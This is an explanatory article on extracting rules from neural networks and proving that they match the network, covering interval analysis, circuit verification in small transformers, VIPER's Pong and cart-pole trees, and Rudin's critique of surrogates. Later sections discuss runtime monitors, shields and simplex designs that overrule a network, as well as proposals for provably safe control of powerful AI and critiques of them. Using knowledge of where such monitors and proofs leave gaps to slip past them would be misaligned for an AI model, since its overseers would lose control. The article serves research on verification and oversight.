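With several layers, the method can fail to prove a correct rule. Suppose two inputs, x and y, lie between 0 and 1, and three hidden units compute x, y and x + y. The output adds the first two units and subtracts the third, so it is always 0, but the method can't rule out an output of 0.5. The hidden units' intervals start as 0 to 1, 0 to 1 and 0 to 2, and requiring an output of at least 0.5 only lowers the last limit from 2 to 1.5. Activations of 1, 1 and 1 fit these intervals and give an output of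 1, although no input produces them. The method applies linear programming to one layer at a time, so it ignores that the third unit is the sum of the other two. Thrun acknowledged this weakness, which can make the method miss correct rules but never accept false ones.

### The robot arm

Thrun tested the method on a network trained to predict the position of a robot arm's tip from the arm's joint angles. The arm stood on a table, and some combinations of angles would drive the tip into the table. Thrun wanted to find rules describing which combinations were safe according to the network's predictions.

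The procedure started from a random combination of angles, which is a very specific rule, and widened the conditions step by step as long as the analysis could still prove the rule. Each new random combination that fell outside all existing rules became the start of another rule. Some rules became very general. Under one, the arm was safe whenever the second joint was at most 90.5° and the third at most 27.3°. This rule had dropped eight of its ten original limits and covered 17.1% of the input space.

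| Rules extracted | Share of input space covered |
|---|---|
| First 10 | 30.2% |
| First 100 | 47.8% |
| First 1,000 | 61.6% |
| First 10,000 | 84.4% |

Thrun writes that about 11 rules were enough, on average, to cover more than half of the space. That is hard to reconcile with the table from the same paper, in which the first 100 rules cover less than half. Both show that progress slowed sharply. Each rule describes a box, but the boundary between safe and unsafe is curved, so ever smaller boxes are needed near it and no finite number will fill the space.

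The rules give an answer only inside the boxes, where they match the network on every input (100% fidelity). The remaining 15.6% of the space lies mostly near the table, where a collision is most likely. The proof shows that the rules match the network's predictions, not that those predictions are correct. If the network has misjudged the arm's position, relying on a proven "safe" rule can still damage the robot.

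Thrun also suggested proposing rules with another method, such as a decision-tree learner, and checking them with validity interval analysis. Someone could then try to prove that each leaf of an extracted tree matches the network, and learn which leaves to trust. But he wrote that "neural networks are their own best description", and doubted that any technique could turn arbitrary networks into compact and accurate rules.

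### How hard checking is

In 1996, Golea showed that finding the shortest if-then description of a trained network is computationally hard in the worst case. Checking a description that someone already has is hard too. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* proves that deciding whether a given rule holds for a ReLU network is co-NP-complete. In practice, this means that a wrong rule always has a short refutation, a counterexample, but that probably no efficient algorithm can confirm every correct rule. The result covers ordinary threshold rules, oblique rules and M-of-N rules. (Its author knew of no earlier attempt to verify extracted rules, but Thrun had made one three decades before.)

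Checking a rule is easy for any one on/off pattern of the units, but hard overall because n units can have up to 2ⁿ patterns, as in the exact trees described earlier. The hardness proof uses a network that evaluates a logical formula, so that the rule "the output never reaches 1" is correct exactly when no assignment of true/false values makes the formula true. A fast way to check rules would therefore solve logical satisfiability, which is NP-hard.

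We can also check whether a set of rules is consistent, meaning that some network could obey all of them. For example, "if x ≤ 0, then the output is 0" and "if x is between −1 and 1, then the output is 1" contradict each other at x = 0. If the rules are inconsistent, at least one was extracted incorrectly, and we can find this out without running the network. However, checking consistency is at least as hard as checking a rule.

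The same paper proves a limit on rules for networks that output quantities. Each rule only restricts the output to a fixed range when the input meets certain conditions. A finite set of such rules can fully determine a ReLU network's function only if the network always gives the same output. Otherwise, a slightly different function would also satisfy every rule. This limit doesn't apply to rules that predict classes, as Craven's three rules show, or to descriptions that give a formula for the output.

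These are worst-case results, and many practical problems are much easier. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, solvers for one widely used class of optimisation problems have become a thousand to a million times faster since the early 2000s, through better algorithms and hardware.

### Exact trees for tree ensembles

Exact extraction is possible when the original model has a convenient structure, as tree ensembles do. In *Born-Again Tree Ensembles*, Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer (2020) search for the smallest single decision tree that gives the same answer as an ensemble on every possible input.

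Every test in the ensemble compares one feature with a threshold, so the thresholds divide the input space into a grid of cells, and the ensemble gives the same answer everywhere inside a cell. Suppose three trees vote on whether an input belongs to class 1, and their tests are x1 > 2, x1 > 3 and x1 > 5. At least two trees vote yes exactly when x1 > 3, so that one test can replace all three trees. If the trees instead test three different features, the smallest equivalent tree has depth three, which is the worst case because an equivalent tree never needs to be deeper than the sum of the original trees' depths.

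The algorithm works on rectangular regions of the grid. A region whose cells all have the same class needs no tests. For any other region, the algorithm tries each possible split, finds the best tree for each side, and keeps the split that gives the smallest total depth. It stores the result for each region so it never solves the same region twice. The number of regions still grows quickly. Five features with nine thresholds each give 100,000 cells and about 500 million regions.

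Vidal and colleagues prove that finding the smallest tree that matches an ensemble is NP-hard, and that even checking whether a tree matches is hard. Their algorithm still found provably smallest trees for many real datasets. It gets much slower as the number of features grows, so they also provide a faster version whose trees match the ensemble everywhere but may not be the smallest.

Exact agreement can make a tree harder to read, even when the algorithm finishes. *Unboxing Tree Ensembles for interpretability* (2023) notes that trees that exactly reproduce an ensemble can contain many regions that contribute nothing to classifying the samples. A reader then has to follow tests that only reproduce the ensemble's behaviour on inputs that may never occur.

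The method doesn't transfer to neural networks. A ReLU network's boundaries can run in any direction, so a grid of single-feature thresholds can't capture them. The exact trees with oblique tests described earlier do capture them, but can be far too large to use.

### Present-day solvers and local proofs

Modern verifiers still compute bounds on activations, as Thrun did, but they keep more information between layers. α,β-CROWN, one of the leading tools, bounds each unit by linear functions of the inputs instead of an interval. In the example with x, y and x + y, the functions cancel, which immediately proves that the output is 0. When the bounds are too loose, the tool splits the problem into two cases, one with a particular ReLU on and one with it off.

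In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) used the verifier α,β-CROWN to compare networks with their circuits. A circuit here is a subset of a network's components that should reproduce the network's behaviour when the other components are set to a constant. They joined the network and the circuit into one larger network with a shared input, and tried to prove with the verifier that the two outputs stay within a fixed tolerance of each other. Their algorithm starts with the whole network and removes one component at a time, keeping each removal only if the proof still succeeds.

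They compared this with the usual approach, which tests agreement on sampled inputs. The table gives the share of circuits tested this way that stayed within the tolerance throughout a small neighbourhood of the inputs. All the proved circuits stay within the tolerance there.

| Image task | Sampled circuits that hold | Time by sampling | Time by proof | Components: sampling | Components: proof |
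|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 46.5% | 0.23 s | 2,971 s | 16.5 | 19.2 |
| MNIST (digits) | 19.2% | 0.31 s | 612 s | 12.6 | 15.8 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 27.6% | 0.11 s | 991 s | 28.9 | 29.6 |
| TaxiNet (aircraft taxiing) | 9.5% | 0.01 s | 180 s | 5.8 | 6.8 |

On every task, more than half of the sampled circuits failed, although each had passed its own test. Keeping an average of one to three more components fixed this. But the proofs took thousands of times longer, and they cover only small changes to particular images, so they don't show that a circuit and the network agree on images in general.

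*Probabilistic ML Verification via Weighted Model Integration* (2024) calculates the probability that a network and a random-forest surrogate disagree near a given input. This approach falls between testing a sample of inputs and proving equivalence, so a surrogate with a few rare counterexamples can still get a useful guarantee. The calculation was very demanding even for a forest of eight trees.

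For language models, researchers have so far proved agreement one layer at a time. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) studied transcoders and sparse autoencoders, which use the same kind of sparse features to reconstruct a layer's activations. They considered the activations produced when synonyms replace words in a sentence, along with all the activations in between, and bounded the largest error the transcoder or autoencoder could make over that set.

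For an early layer of GPT-2, the proven error of the sparse autoencoder was below 1 in every dimension for a typical sentence. The synonyms themselves changed the model's activations by about as much, so the error was not small in comparison. The proven errors were larger in later layers. Deliberate attacks also found larger actual errors there, so loose bounds don't fully explain the increase.

Training the autoencoder to make the proof easier cut the bound for one layer by about 90%. Even then, Ladner and Althoff could guarantee that two or three of the 20 most active features, at most, would stay in the top 20 when the wording changed. Part of the instability comes from GPT-2 itself, whose predicted next token changed in 21% of cases when a synonym replaced a single word. Ladner and Althoff's verifier can't yet follow a set of inputs through the whole model, so the layer-by-layer bounds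 don't guarantee anything about its output.

Local proofs can also correct claims about individual components. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a transformer with two attention heads and perfect accuracy on a task that involves repeated tokens. One head's attention followed the repeated token when the input changed. Removing that head reduced accuracy on altered inputs, while removing the other preserved it. A common heuristic would have removed the head that followed the token because it had the smaller gradient, meaning that small changes to it affected the output less.

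### Circuits that failed on fresh prompts

Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, tried to prove claims about a language model he had trained with components that a solver can handle more easily. The model was the size of the smallest GPT-2, with 144 attention heads. One task was to close a quotation with the right mark (single or double), and the other was to close a bracket with the right type (square or curly). Only these two options counted in each task, so agreement here means choosing the same one of two tokens.

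He first looked for small circuits in the trained model. In each round, he selected circuits using all the prompts seen so far, then tested them once on new prompts.

| Round | Prompts used for selection | Quote circuit on new prompts | Bracket circuit on new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 256 | 256 of 256 | 247 of 256 |
| B | 512 | 256 of 256 | 255 of 256 |
| C | 768 | 511 of 512 | 512 of 512 |

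In round A, the bracket circuit was right on all 256 prompts used to select it but wrong on 3.5% of new ones. A perfect score on those 256 prompts would have limited the error rate to about 1.2%, with 95% confidence, if they had not been used to choose the circuit. In round C, the bracket circuit reached a perfect score only by growing to 340 connections and keeping all 144 heads, so it hardly simplified the model. The quote circuit had 17 connections and missed one prompt.

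Somani points out that both tasks need essentially the same algorithm, which finds the opening symbol and copies its type. The difference in circuit size therefore reflects how this model happens to spread the work over its components, and is weak evidence about how difficult the tasks are.

An earlier pilot had seemed to find exact circuits for both tasks on 128 prompts, but these were only 16 prompts repeated eight times. Somani therefore stopped counting the result as evidence of generalisation.

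In a separate experiment, Somani used a solver to check short programs that described circuits from other, sparser transformers. He trained a small ReLU network to reproduce each circuit's choices, checked that the two matched on every input in a limited domain, and then used the solver to compare the program with the small network. The quote program agreed with the circuit on all the data used to choose the program. But the solver found a three-symbol counterexample, `!"!`, for which the circuit chose a single quotation mark and the program chose a double one. The bracket program passed the same check over its whole domain.

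### A circuit built to be proved

After the searches failed to find a small exact circuit, Somani changed the model until he could prove one. He first replaced the attention patterns of two of the heads involved in closing quotations with short programs that select positions in the text by fixed rules. Like the programs described earlier that imitate attention heads, these determine only which positions a head attends to.

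Retraining the whole model restored its behaviour, but removing the programs afterwards changed none of its choices, so the model had learned to work without them. Somani then removed the two original heads from the unmodified model, and it still chose correctly on 1,256 of 1,280 prompts. The model therefore already had a second way to reach the answer, and retraining had only extended it to the remaining 24 prompts.

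To stop training from strengthening that route, he froze every weight outside the two program heads and adjusted only the weights that carry their output, so with the heads removed, the model behaves exactly as it did before. A final search showed that only one of the two heads was needed. The finished circuit connects the input embedding to the first feedforward layer, that layer to the remaining program head, and that head to the output.

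The solver verified four properties of this circuit on all 1,280 prompts, in 67 seconds:

- It makes the same choice as a reference program.
- Irrelevant changes to the text, within the listed prompts, don't alter its choice.
- Removing any of the three connections changes the choice on 640 prompts.
- Changing every number in the final internal state by up to 0.01 never changes the choice.

Somani acknowledges that the first two could be checked by running the circuit on each prompt. The last needs a proof because there are infinitely many possible changes, but the calculation is short. Suppose the correct mark leads the other by 0.3, and the absolute differences between the two marks' output weights add up to 15. A change of ε in every number can reduce the lead by at most 15ε, so the choice stays the same for any ε below 0.02. Across the 1,280 prompts, the smallest such limit was 0.01515.

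The proof covers only a modified version of GPT-2 and a fixed list of prompts. Adding the programs to the model raised its perplexity on ordinary text by about 4%. Somani also used the listed prompts to build and select the circuit, and he reports a short input outside the list on which the circuit fails. The proof uses exact arithmetic, while a computer running the model rounds its numbers.

The proof doesn't show that the model relies on the circuit either. With both program heads removed, the full model still gets 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts right. An explanation of how the model closes quotations would have to include this second route, which no proof describes. Somani accepts most of these limits and concludes that, at this scale, researchers have to build the object they can verify.

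### Proofs from an understanding of the mechanism

Another way to reduce the computation is to use an explanation of the network to shorten the proof. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) trained 151 small transformers, each with one layer and one attention head, to return the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. It proved lower limits on the networks' accuracy over all possible inputs. Because the correct answer is always the largest number, these limits also apply to the fidelity of the program "return the largest number".

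There are about 16.8 million possible inputs, few enough to run the network on all of them. The researchers used this exhaustive check as a baseline and looked for proofs that need less computation. They found that the networks attend much more to larger numbers and copy whatever they attend to. The output is therefore close to a weighted average over the inputs, so checking simple sequences can prove that the network is right on more complicated ones. For example, the network must be right on the sequence 50, 12, 33, 20 if it is right on every sequence that contains 50, ends in 20 and fills the other places with only one further number from the original.

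| Proof | Approximate operations | Average proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 141 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only the simple sequences | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the attention pattern, with careful bounds | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with cruder bounds | 2 million | 34.9% |

The second proof takes about four million times less computation than the first and loses fewer than five percentage points. The proofs that take even less computation lose much more because they bound parts of the network separately. Suppose one part adds 0 to the correct answer's lead on some inputs and 10 on others, while another part does the reverse. The lead is always 10, but adding the two worst cases gives 0. Small errors in approximating each part can compound in the same way until the proof guarantees nothing useful, even if they nearly cancel in the real network. Gross and colleagues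 consider this the main obstacle to larger proofs, and suspect that there is often no short explanation of why the errors cancel.

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) applied the approach to networks with one hidden layer that learned to combine two rearrangements of five items into one. There are 120 rearrangements, so there are 14,400 possible inputs. Two earlier studies had explained such networks differently. Wu and colleagues found a structure that both had missed and used it to build an idealised version of each network. If the idealised version favours the correct answer by more than the largest possible difference between the two networks' outputs could overturn, the real network must also be correct on that input.

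Their proof ran three times faster than trying every input, and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained. They could not get any useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone. This kind of proof therefore tests an explanation more strictly than a fidelity score, because the program "combine the two rearrangements" would have the same fidelity whichever explanation was right. A failed proof is harder to interpret, because the explanation may be wrong or incomplete for the other 55% of the networks, or the bounds may be too loose.

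## Deploying the rules or keeping the network: which guarantees carry over

Proofs that extracted rules match the network exist only for small networks, narrow domains or single components. Without such a proof, the value of proving something about the rules depends on which of the two makes the decisions. People can run the rules instead of the network, keep the network and use the rules to explain it, or run both and let the rules overrule the network.

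| Arrangement | What a proof about the rules establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Rules replace the network | The deployed system has the property throughout the declared domain | Whether the rules perform well enough, and whether the domain and any model of the environment fit reality |
| Rules explain the network | The network has the property wherever the two agree | Every input on which they disagree |
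| Rules overrule the network | The combined system has the property, if the monitor checks every decision | Whether a safe action is always available, and how much performance the overruling costs |

### From the rules to the network

Suppose a network recommends drug doses, and someone has proved that the extracted rules never recommend more than 50 mg to a patient with kidney disease. Wherever the network and the rules give the same dose, the network obeys the limit too. It can break the limit only where they disagree, so if the proof covers every input that occurs in use:

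share of inputs on which the network violates the property ≤ 1 − fidelity

Both sides refer to the distribution of inputs in use. If some of those inputs fall outside the domain of the proof, we have to add their share to the right-hand side.

At 99.9% fidelity, the network and the rules disagree on about 1,000 of a million decisions, and every disagreement could be an overdose. If 2% of patients have kidney disease, all 1,000 could fall among those 20,000 people, and one in 20 of them would get an overdose. There might also be no overdoses, since a case where the network recommends 20 mg and the rules recommend 30 mg breaks no limit. The figure of 1,000 no longer holds if an attacker picks the inputs, because an attacker who finds one harmful counterexample can submit it a million times and get a million violations.

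When fidelity is estimated by sampling, the bound is of limited use, because anyone who can run the network on test patients can also compare each dose with the dose limit directly. Violations of that limit are a subset of the network's disagreements with the rules, so counting them gives a bound at least as tight and doesn't require the rules. The rules help if someone has proved a bound on the disagreement, or if the property is hard to check from the network's outputs.

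Fidelity often helps least with properties that are hard to check. One example is the property that no change of under 1% in a patient's measurements alters the recommendation. A single counterexample among all the inputs near the patient's is enough to violate it. Counterexamples could make up only 0.1% of all inputs and still lie close to almost every patient.

Mistakes also add up when a network controls something over time. Suppose the rules provably never lose a game of 250 moves, and the network matches them on 99.9% of the positions that arise when it plays. They then disagree an average of 0.25 times per game, so up to a quarter of games could contain a disagreement. Until the first one, the network plays exactly as the rules would and is safe. Afterwards it may reach positions that the rules would have avoided, so the proof no longer guarantees that it won't lose.

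### Copying a controller

If the rules replace the network, any proof about the rules applies directly to the deployed system, so no bound on how much the rules and the network differ is needed. The rules then have to perform well on their own. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, an algorithm that extracts decision trees from networks trained to choose actions by trial and error.

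Fitting a tree to a record of the network's actions often fails. In cart-pole, a standard test in which a cart moves to keep a pole balanced, a good network keeps the pole nearly upright, so the record contains only nearly upright poles. Eventually the tree makes a slightly wrong push, and the pole tilts further than in any recorded example. The tree has no data for this state, so its next push is likely to be worse. The tree can therefore have high fidelity on the network's states and still fail when it controls the cart.

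VIPER builds on DAgger, an algorithm published in 2011 that collects data from the states the copy reaches:

1. Run the network, and record each state it meets and the action it takes.
2. Fit a tree to the record.
3. Run the tree, and look up what the network would have done in each state the tree reached.
4. Add these examples to the record and fit a new tree.
5. Repeat, then keep the tree that performs best in validation.

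For the video game Pong, Bastani and his co-authors went through 80 rounds with ten runs each.

DAgger treats all disagreements alike, although most hardly matter. VIPER also uses the network's Q-function, which estimates the total future reward if the controller takes a given action now and the network chooses every action after that. VIPER weights each state by the difference in estimated reward between the network's choice and the worst action. If three actions have estimated rewards of 20, 20 and 19.9, the weight is 0.1. If the estimates are 20, 12 and 12, the weight is 8, so VIPER is 80 times as likely to pick that example when it samples the data for the next tree.

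An example from the paper shows that plain fidelity can be badly misleading. A controller starts in the middle of a corridor. The network moves left and turns off just before the end, where it collects a reward of, say, 300. A copy that always moves left matches the network on 99.7% of steps, but misses the turn and gets no reward. Another copy that always moves right matches the network on only 0.3% of steps, but collects a different reward of more than 299.

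Bastani and colleagues prove that weighting by the Q-function improves DAgger's guarantee. In DAgger's bound, the lost reward can grow with the square of the number of steps, because one mistake in a critical state may lose all the reward that follows. With the weights, the loss grows only in proportion to the number of steps, if the copy is accurate in critical states. But the proof requires a learning method with properties that decision-tree learners lack, so for trees the weighting is a heuristic.

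It worked well in practice. To get a perfect score at Pong, VIPER needed a tree of 769 nodes, while DAgger needed 7,967.

### What VIPER's proofs cover

| Task | Nodes in tree | Tree's reward | Network's reward | Proved about the tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 | How far five particular states can change before its action changes |
| Toy Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 | It never loses, after a repair |
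| Cart-pole | 3 | 200 | 200 | The pole stays up for ten steps |
| Half-cheetah (a simulated running robot) | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 | Nothing |

Bastani and his co-authors had no mathematical model of how Atari Pong behaves, so they couldn't prove that the tree wins. They proved only that small changes to each of five game states don't change the tree's action, which took less than three seconds per state. For a network playing the same game, an exact verifier took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of the states and timed out after an hour on the fifth. The tree also takes the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle as input, not the screen image, so the proof doesn't cover faults in the software that measures them from the image.

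For a stronger result, they wrote a toy version of Pong in which a wall replaces the opponent. The screen is 20 units high and the ball moves vertically by at least one unit per step, so it can travel down and back up within 40 steps. They used a solver to check whether the ball, starting anywhere in the top half, always returns there within 40 steps. If it does, the same argument applies from each new position, so the tree never loses.

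The solver found a counterexample. When the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle swung back and forth and could miss it. The tree had played perfectly in tests, but even 50 perfect games would have bounded its failure rate only at about 6%. Either of two repairs let the solver complete the proof in under five seconds. One added a node at the top of the tree to choose a safer action. The other made the paddle longer, which changes the game but leaves the tree as it was.

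The original network did not fail on this counterexample, so the extraction introduced the fault. The repaired tree is safe because somebody corrected it, not because it copied the network well. We can't infer from the fault or the proof whether the network ever loses.

The cart-pole proofs depend on more assumptions. The researchers wanted to show that the pole never falls, but they proved only that it stays up for ten steps, from a small range of starting states and using a linear approximation of the physics. They also tried to prove stability, meaning that the cart and pole settle at their target, but neither the network nor the tree extracted from it was stable. They did prove stability for another tree, which they trained to copy a conventional controller calculated from the equations of motion. This shows that a tree can be stable, but that tree's stability did not come from the network.

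### How much performance the rules lose

Three of the four trees matched their networks' rewards, and the tree for the half-cheetah, a running robot, lost about 4%. Tree size is a better guide to the difficulty. The cart-pole tree needed three nodes. The half-cheetah tree needed almost 10,000, which is too many to read, and nobody proved anything about it. The trees distilled from communication policies, described earlier, also had thousands of nodes.

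Programmatic policies are short programs that choose actions, such as "if the pole leans right and is still falling, push right". They can be much more compact than trees, but good ones are harder to find. Bastani and his co-authors report that the programs from one 2018 system did worse than networks even on cart-pole. Exact conversions of ReLU networks into programs lose no reward, but the programs can grow as large as the exact trees.

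More recent evidence comes from language models, though it concerns prediction rather than control. In the 2026 experiments described earlier, predictions got worse when formulas replaced a few feedforward layers or when programs replaced a quarter of the attention heads, even though most of each model still ran as a network. The results so far therefore support replacing a network with rules when a few measured quantities describe the situation, as in cart-pole, but give little reason to expect this to work for tasks that depend on images or language.

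### Rules that overrule the network

The transfer result is much more useful when the rules run alongside the network. If the rules provably obey the dose limit, every overdose the network recommends is a disagreement, which a computer can detect before anyone gives the drug. With 99.9% fidelity, a pharmacist reviewing every disagreement would check about 1,000 of a million recommendations, including every overdose.

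The same high fidelity makes the rules a poor check for errors that the proof doesn't cover. Rules that copy a network closely also copy most of its mistakes, and comparing their outputs with the network's can't reveal the mistakes they share. Comparing the network with an independently built model would reveal more of them.

If the system uses the rules' answer whenever the rules and the network disagree, it always gives the rules' answer and the network has no effect. A monitor therefore has to allow a range of actions. The dose limit needs no extracted rules, since a single line of code can cap the dose at 50 mg. Extracted rules are more useful when the safety of an action depends on what happens next.

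Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, distinguish proofs about single decisions from proofs about whole sequences. Proofs about sequences give stronger protection, because a controller may pass every single-decision check and still drift into danger through small errors. They also take much more computation, because they have to include the environment. Shields, which replace a network's unsafe actions while it runs, can protect whole sequences, but Marzari and colleagues note that researchers have demonstrated them mainly in small environments with a limited number of distinct states.

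An existing engineering design for this, the simplex architecture, pairs an advanced controller with a simpler, more conservative one. The advanced controller may do anything as long as the simple one could still bring the system back to safety. A tree like the one for toy Pong could be the simple controller. Before each of the network's moves, the monitor would calculate whether the tree could still save the ball afterwards. If not, the tree would move instead. The pair would then never lose the toy game. Even if the tree and the network disagreed on most moves, this low fidelity would affect only how the game looks.

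This guarantee still requires a correct model of the game, accurate measurements and enough time to calculate. The simple controller must also be able to recover from the starting state, because otherwise the monitor has no safe action to choose.

### The proposal to replace networks with verified code

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) made the most ambitious case for replacing the network. It proposed that powerful AI systems should run as proof-carrying code, software that comes with a proof that it meets a formal specification. Secure hardware would check the proof and refuse to run any code without one. Neural networks would help discover algorithms, but the deployed code would generally not be a network, because Tegmark and Omohundro considered the inner workings of language models too messy to verify.

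They divide the work into four tasks: discovering the algorithm, writing the specification, writing code that meets it, and proving that it does. People would keep control of the specification. A language model could write the code directly, or another AI system could study a trained network and translate what the network has learned into code. Michaud and colleagues, including Tegmark, described MIPS, the system that turned small recurrent networks into Python, as a modest first step in this direction.

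In Zhou's terms, this is extraction *using* a network. The proof shows that the code meets its specification, so the code doesn't have to match the network everywhere. This avoids the transfer problem, as long as the specification captures everything that matters.

Tegmark and Omohundro expect no loss of performance. They argue that networks learn better than other programs because training can improve the weights in small steps, while a search through possible programs has to jump between separate candidates. Once training has found a good algorithm, a network is only one way to run it, and ordinary code could be just as fast.

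In one sense this must be true, since a network is already a program, and code that listed all its multiplications and additions would perform equally well. But that code would be no easier to verify than the network. The proposal needs code structured enough to verify, and the argument doesn't show that such code exists for every skill a network can learn. For some networks, the shortest accurate description may be about as long as the network.

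They also argue that this is the only path to guaranteed control. A computer has finitely many states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate the property, which a powerful adversary may find. This is correct in principle, because one could prove any true property by checking every state. But a device with 1,000 bits of memory has about 10³⁰¹ states. The shortest proof may be too long for anyone to find, so a system with no known safety proof may still be safe.

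### Specifications, physics and scale

The specification is the hardest part for the tasks where networks are most useful. Tegmark and Omohundro begin with easier goals, such as proving that nobody can enter a computer without valid credentials. But their examples of tasks where networks outperform handwritten code are translation, image generation and conversation, and nobody has a formal definition of a good translation. Code extracted from a translation network could carry a proof that it never crashes or leaks data. To find out whether it translates well, people would have to compare its output on samples with human judgements or the network's output.

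Dickson raises a different problem in *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*: proofs apply to symbols, but the threats are physical. Engineers formally verified software for the Perseverance Mars lander. This ruled out certain bugs, but not a faulty transistor or a bad landing. According to one analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for about 20% of the failure risk on Mars missions, so even perfect verification would leave the other 80%.

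Dickson's main example is DNA synthesis, where Tegmark and Omohundro want machines that make DNA only with a proof of safety. Dickson replies that predicting the effect of a new virus would require simulating a human body, with about 36 trillion cells, for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. A commenter on the essay objects that the proposals also include narrower goals, such as machines that provably cannot make certain listed pathogens. This goal is much more realistic because a program can compare sequences with a list. Such a check does not establish that an unlisted sequence is harmless, which is the broader claim Dickson attacks.

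Dickson also asks how a buyer would know that a machine is the one described in the proof. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest hardware that erases its cryptographic keys when it detects tampering. This helps against later tampering, but someone still has to establish that the manufacturer built the machine correctly.

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, says that even models with a few billion weights are far too large for verification tools. Proofs that treat rounded arithmetic as exact may also fail to apply to the real model. Tegmark and Omohundro could accept both points, since they want to replace the networks. But Hatfield-Dodds also argues that handwritten or extracted software won't outperform learning at the tasks where learning is strongest, so people would keep using networks for those tasks and still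 have to deal with the risks. The evidence from trees and language models favours Hatfield-Dodds so far, although it comes from current extraction methods and doesn't rule out better ones.

Part of the debate is now about systems that keep the network. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose checking an AI system against a safety specification and a mathematical model of the world. Hatfield-Dodds objects that this only shifts the problem to showing that the model of the world is accurate.

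Ammann, another co-author, argues in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that the model must be sound but need not be exact. A model consisting only of the statement "the temperature stays below 50 degrees" leaves out almost everything, but it can support a proof if the statement is true. A guarantee can also be a limit on probability, such as at most a 1% chance of overheating. As a further safeguard, a monitor can compare the model's predictions with measurements and switch to a backup controller when they diverge.

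This is a good reply to the demand for complete simulations, and it fits the simplex design well, but it still needs evidence that the limits in the model are true. One of Ammann's examples is a table-tennis robot trained in a simulation that represents the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs. The simulation was good enough for the robot to beat most people, but, as Ammann acknowledges, it has no certified limit on its error. Monitoring, too, helps only if the warning comes early enough for the backup controller to recover.

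### Verified code since 2023

Writing proofs has become much easier since 2023. Dickson had expected AI to help with proofs, and thought the main difficulties were modelling and specification. In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues gave language models 12,504 formal specifications and asked for code with a proof. Success rates were 27% in Lean, 44% in Verus and 82% in Dafny, three languages for verified programming. On a related test in Dafny, the best result had risen from 68% to 96% within a year.

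By late 2026, AI systems were verifying software that people use every day. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that people had missed for years. Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini*, report that AI agents wrote over three million lines of Lean proof to verify the core cryptographic protections of the messaging app Signal down to individual machine instructions.

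These results show that AI systems can now prove that widely used code meets a specification. They don't test the extraction step, because the libraries and Signal were ordinary software from the start, and the benchmark began with specifications. Cryptography also suits formal specification unusually well. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, observe in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing the specification, the model and the assumptions.

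A correct proof also doesn't cover the software that the verified program depends on. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes testing a verified version of the compression library zlib with many unusual inputs, which exposed a buffer overflow, a common kind of security flaw, in the Lean runtime, the software that the program needs to run. The proof also depends on the proof checker. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) mentions a soundness bug in Lean, the kind of fault that can let a checker accept a false proof, and recommends extra tests before relying on AI-written Lean code. Extracted rules would depend on the same supporting software, even if they matched their network perfectly.

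## How extracted rules compare with systems built symbolic from the start

In a system built with symbolic rules from the start, the rules people read are the ones that make the decisions, so there is no need to measure fidelity. Designers can build in constraints that every output is guaranteed to satisfy, and anything they prove about the rules also holds for the system in use.

Extracted rules that replace a network, like VIPER's Pong tree, have the same benefits as a system built symbolic from the start. A system built that way therefore has an advantage mainly over extracted rules that only explain a network. The size of that advantage depends on how much of the system consists of rules, because many such systems still use a network to turn raw input into symbols.

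### Rudin's argument and the replies

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that an explanation with perfect fidelity would make the original model unnecessary, since people could use the explanation instead. An explanation with less than perfect fidelity is sometimes wrong. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong in one case out of ten, and users can't tell which cases those are. Rudin concludes that they can trust neither the explanation nor the model.

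The first half of the argument holds only for explanations that people can read. A decision tree that exactly reproduces a ReLU network has perfect fidelity, but replacing the network with millions of unreadable branches gains nothing. The second half is a little too strong, because anyone who can run both models can check whether their outputs match on a given case, although this doesn't show whether the models reached those outputs in the same way.

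Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, found that the linear model used race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race beyond its correlation with age and criminal record. A surrogate can predict a model's outputs well from a feature that the model never sees, so it may give the wrong reasons for those outputs.

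Rudin would use a readable model from the start, such as this rule list for predicting an arrest within two years:

- if the person is 18 to 20 and male, predict an arrest;
- otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, predict an arrest;
- otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest;
- otherwise, predict no arrest.

On data from Broward County, Florida, the list had error rates similar to those of COMPAS, which needs over 130 answers about each person. If each answer has a 1% chance of a typing error, about 73% of forms contain at least one error.

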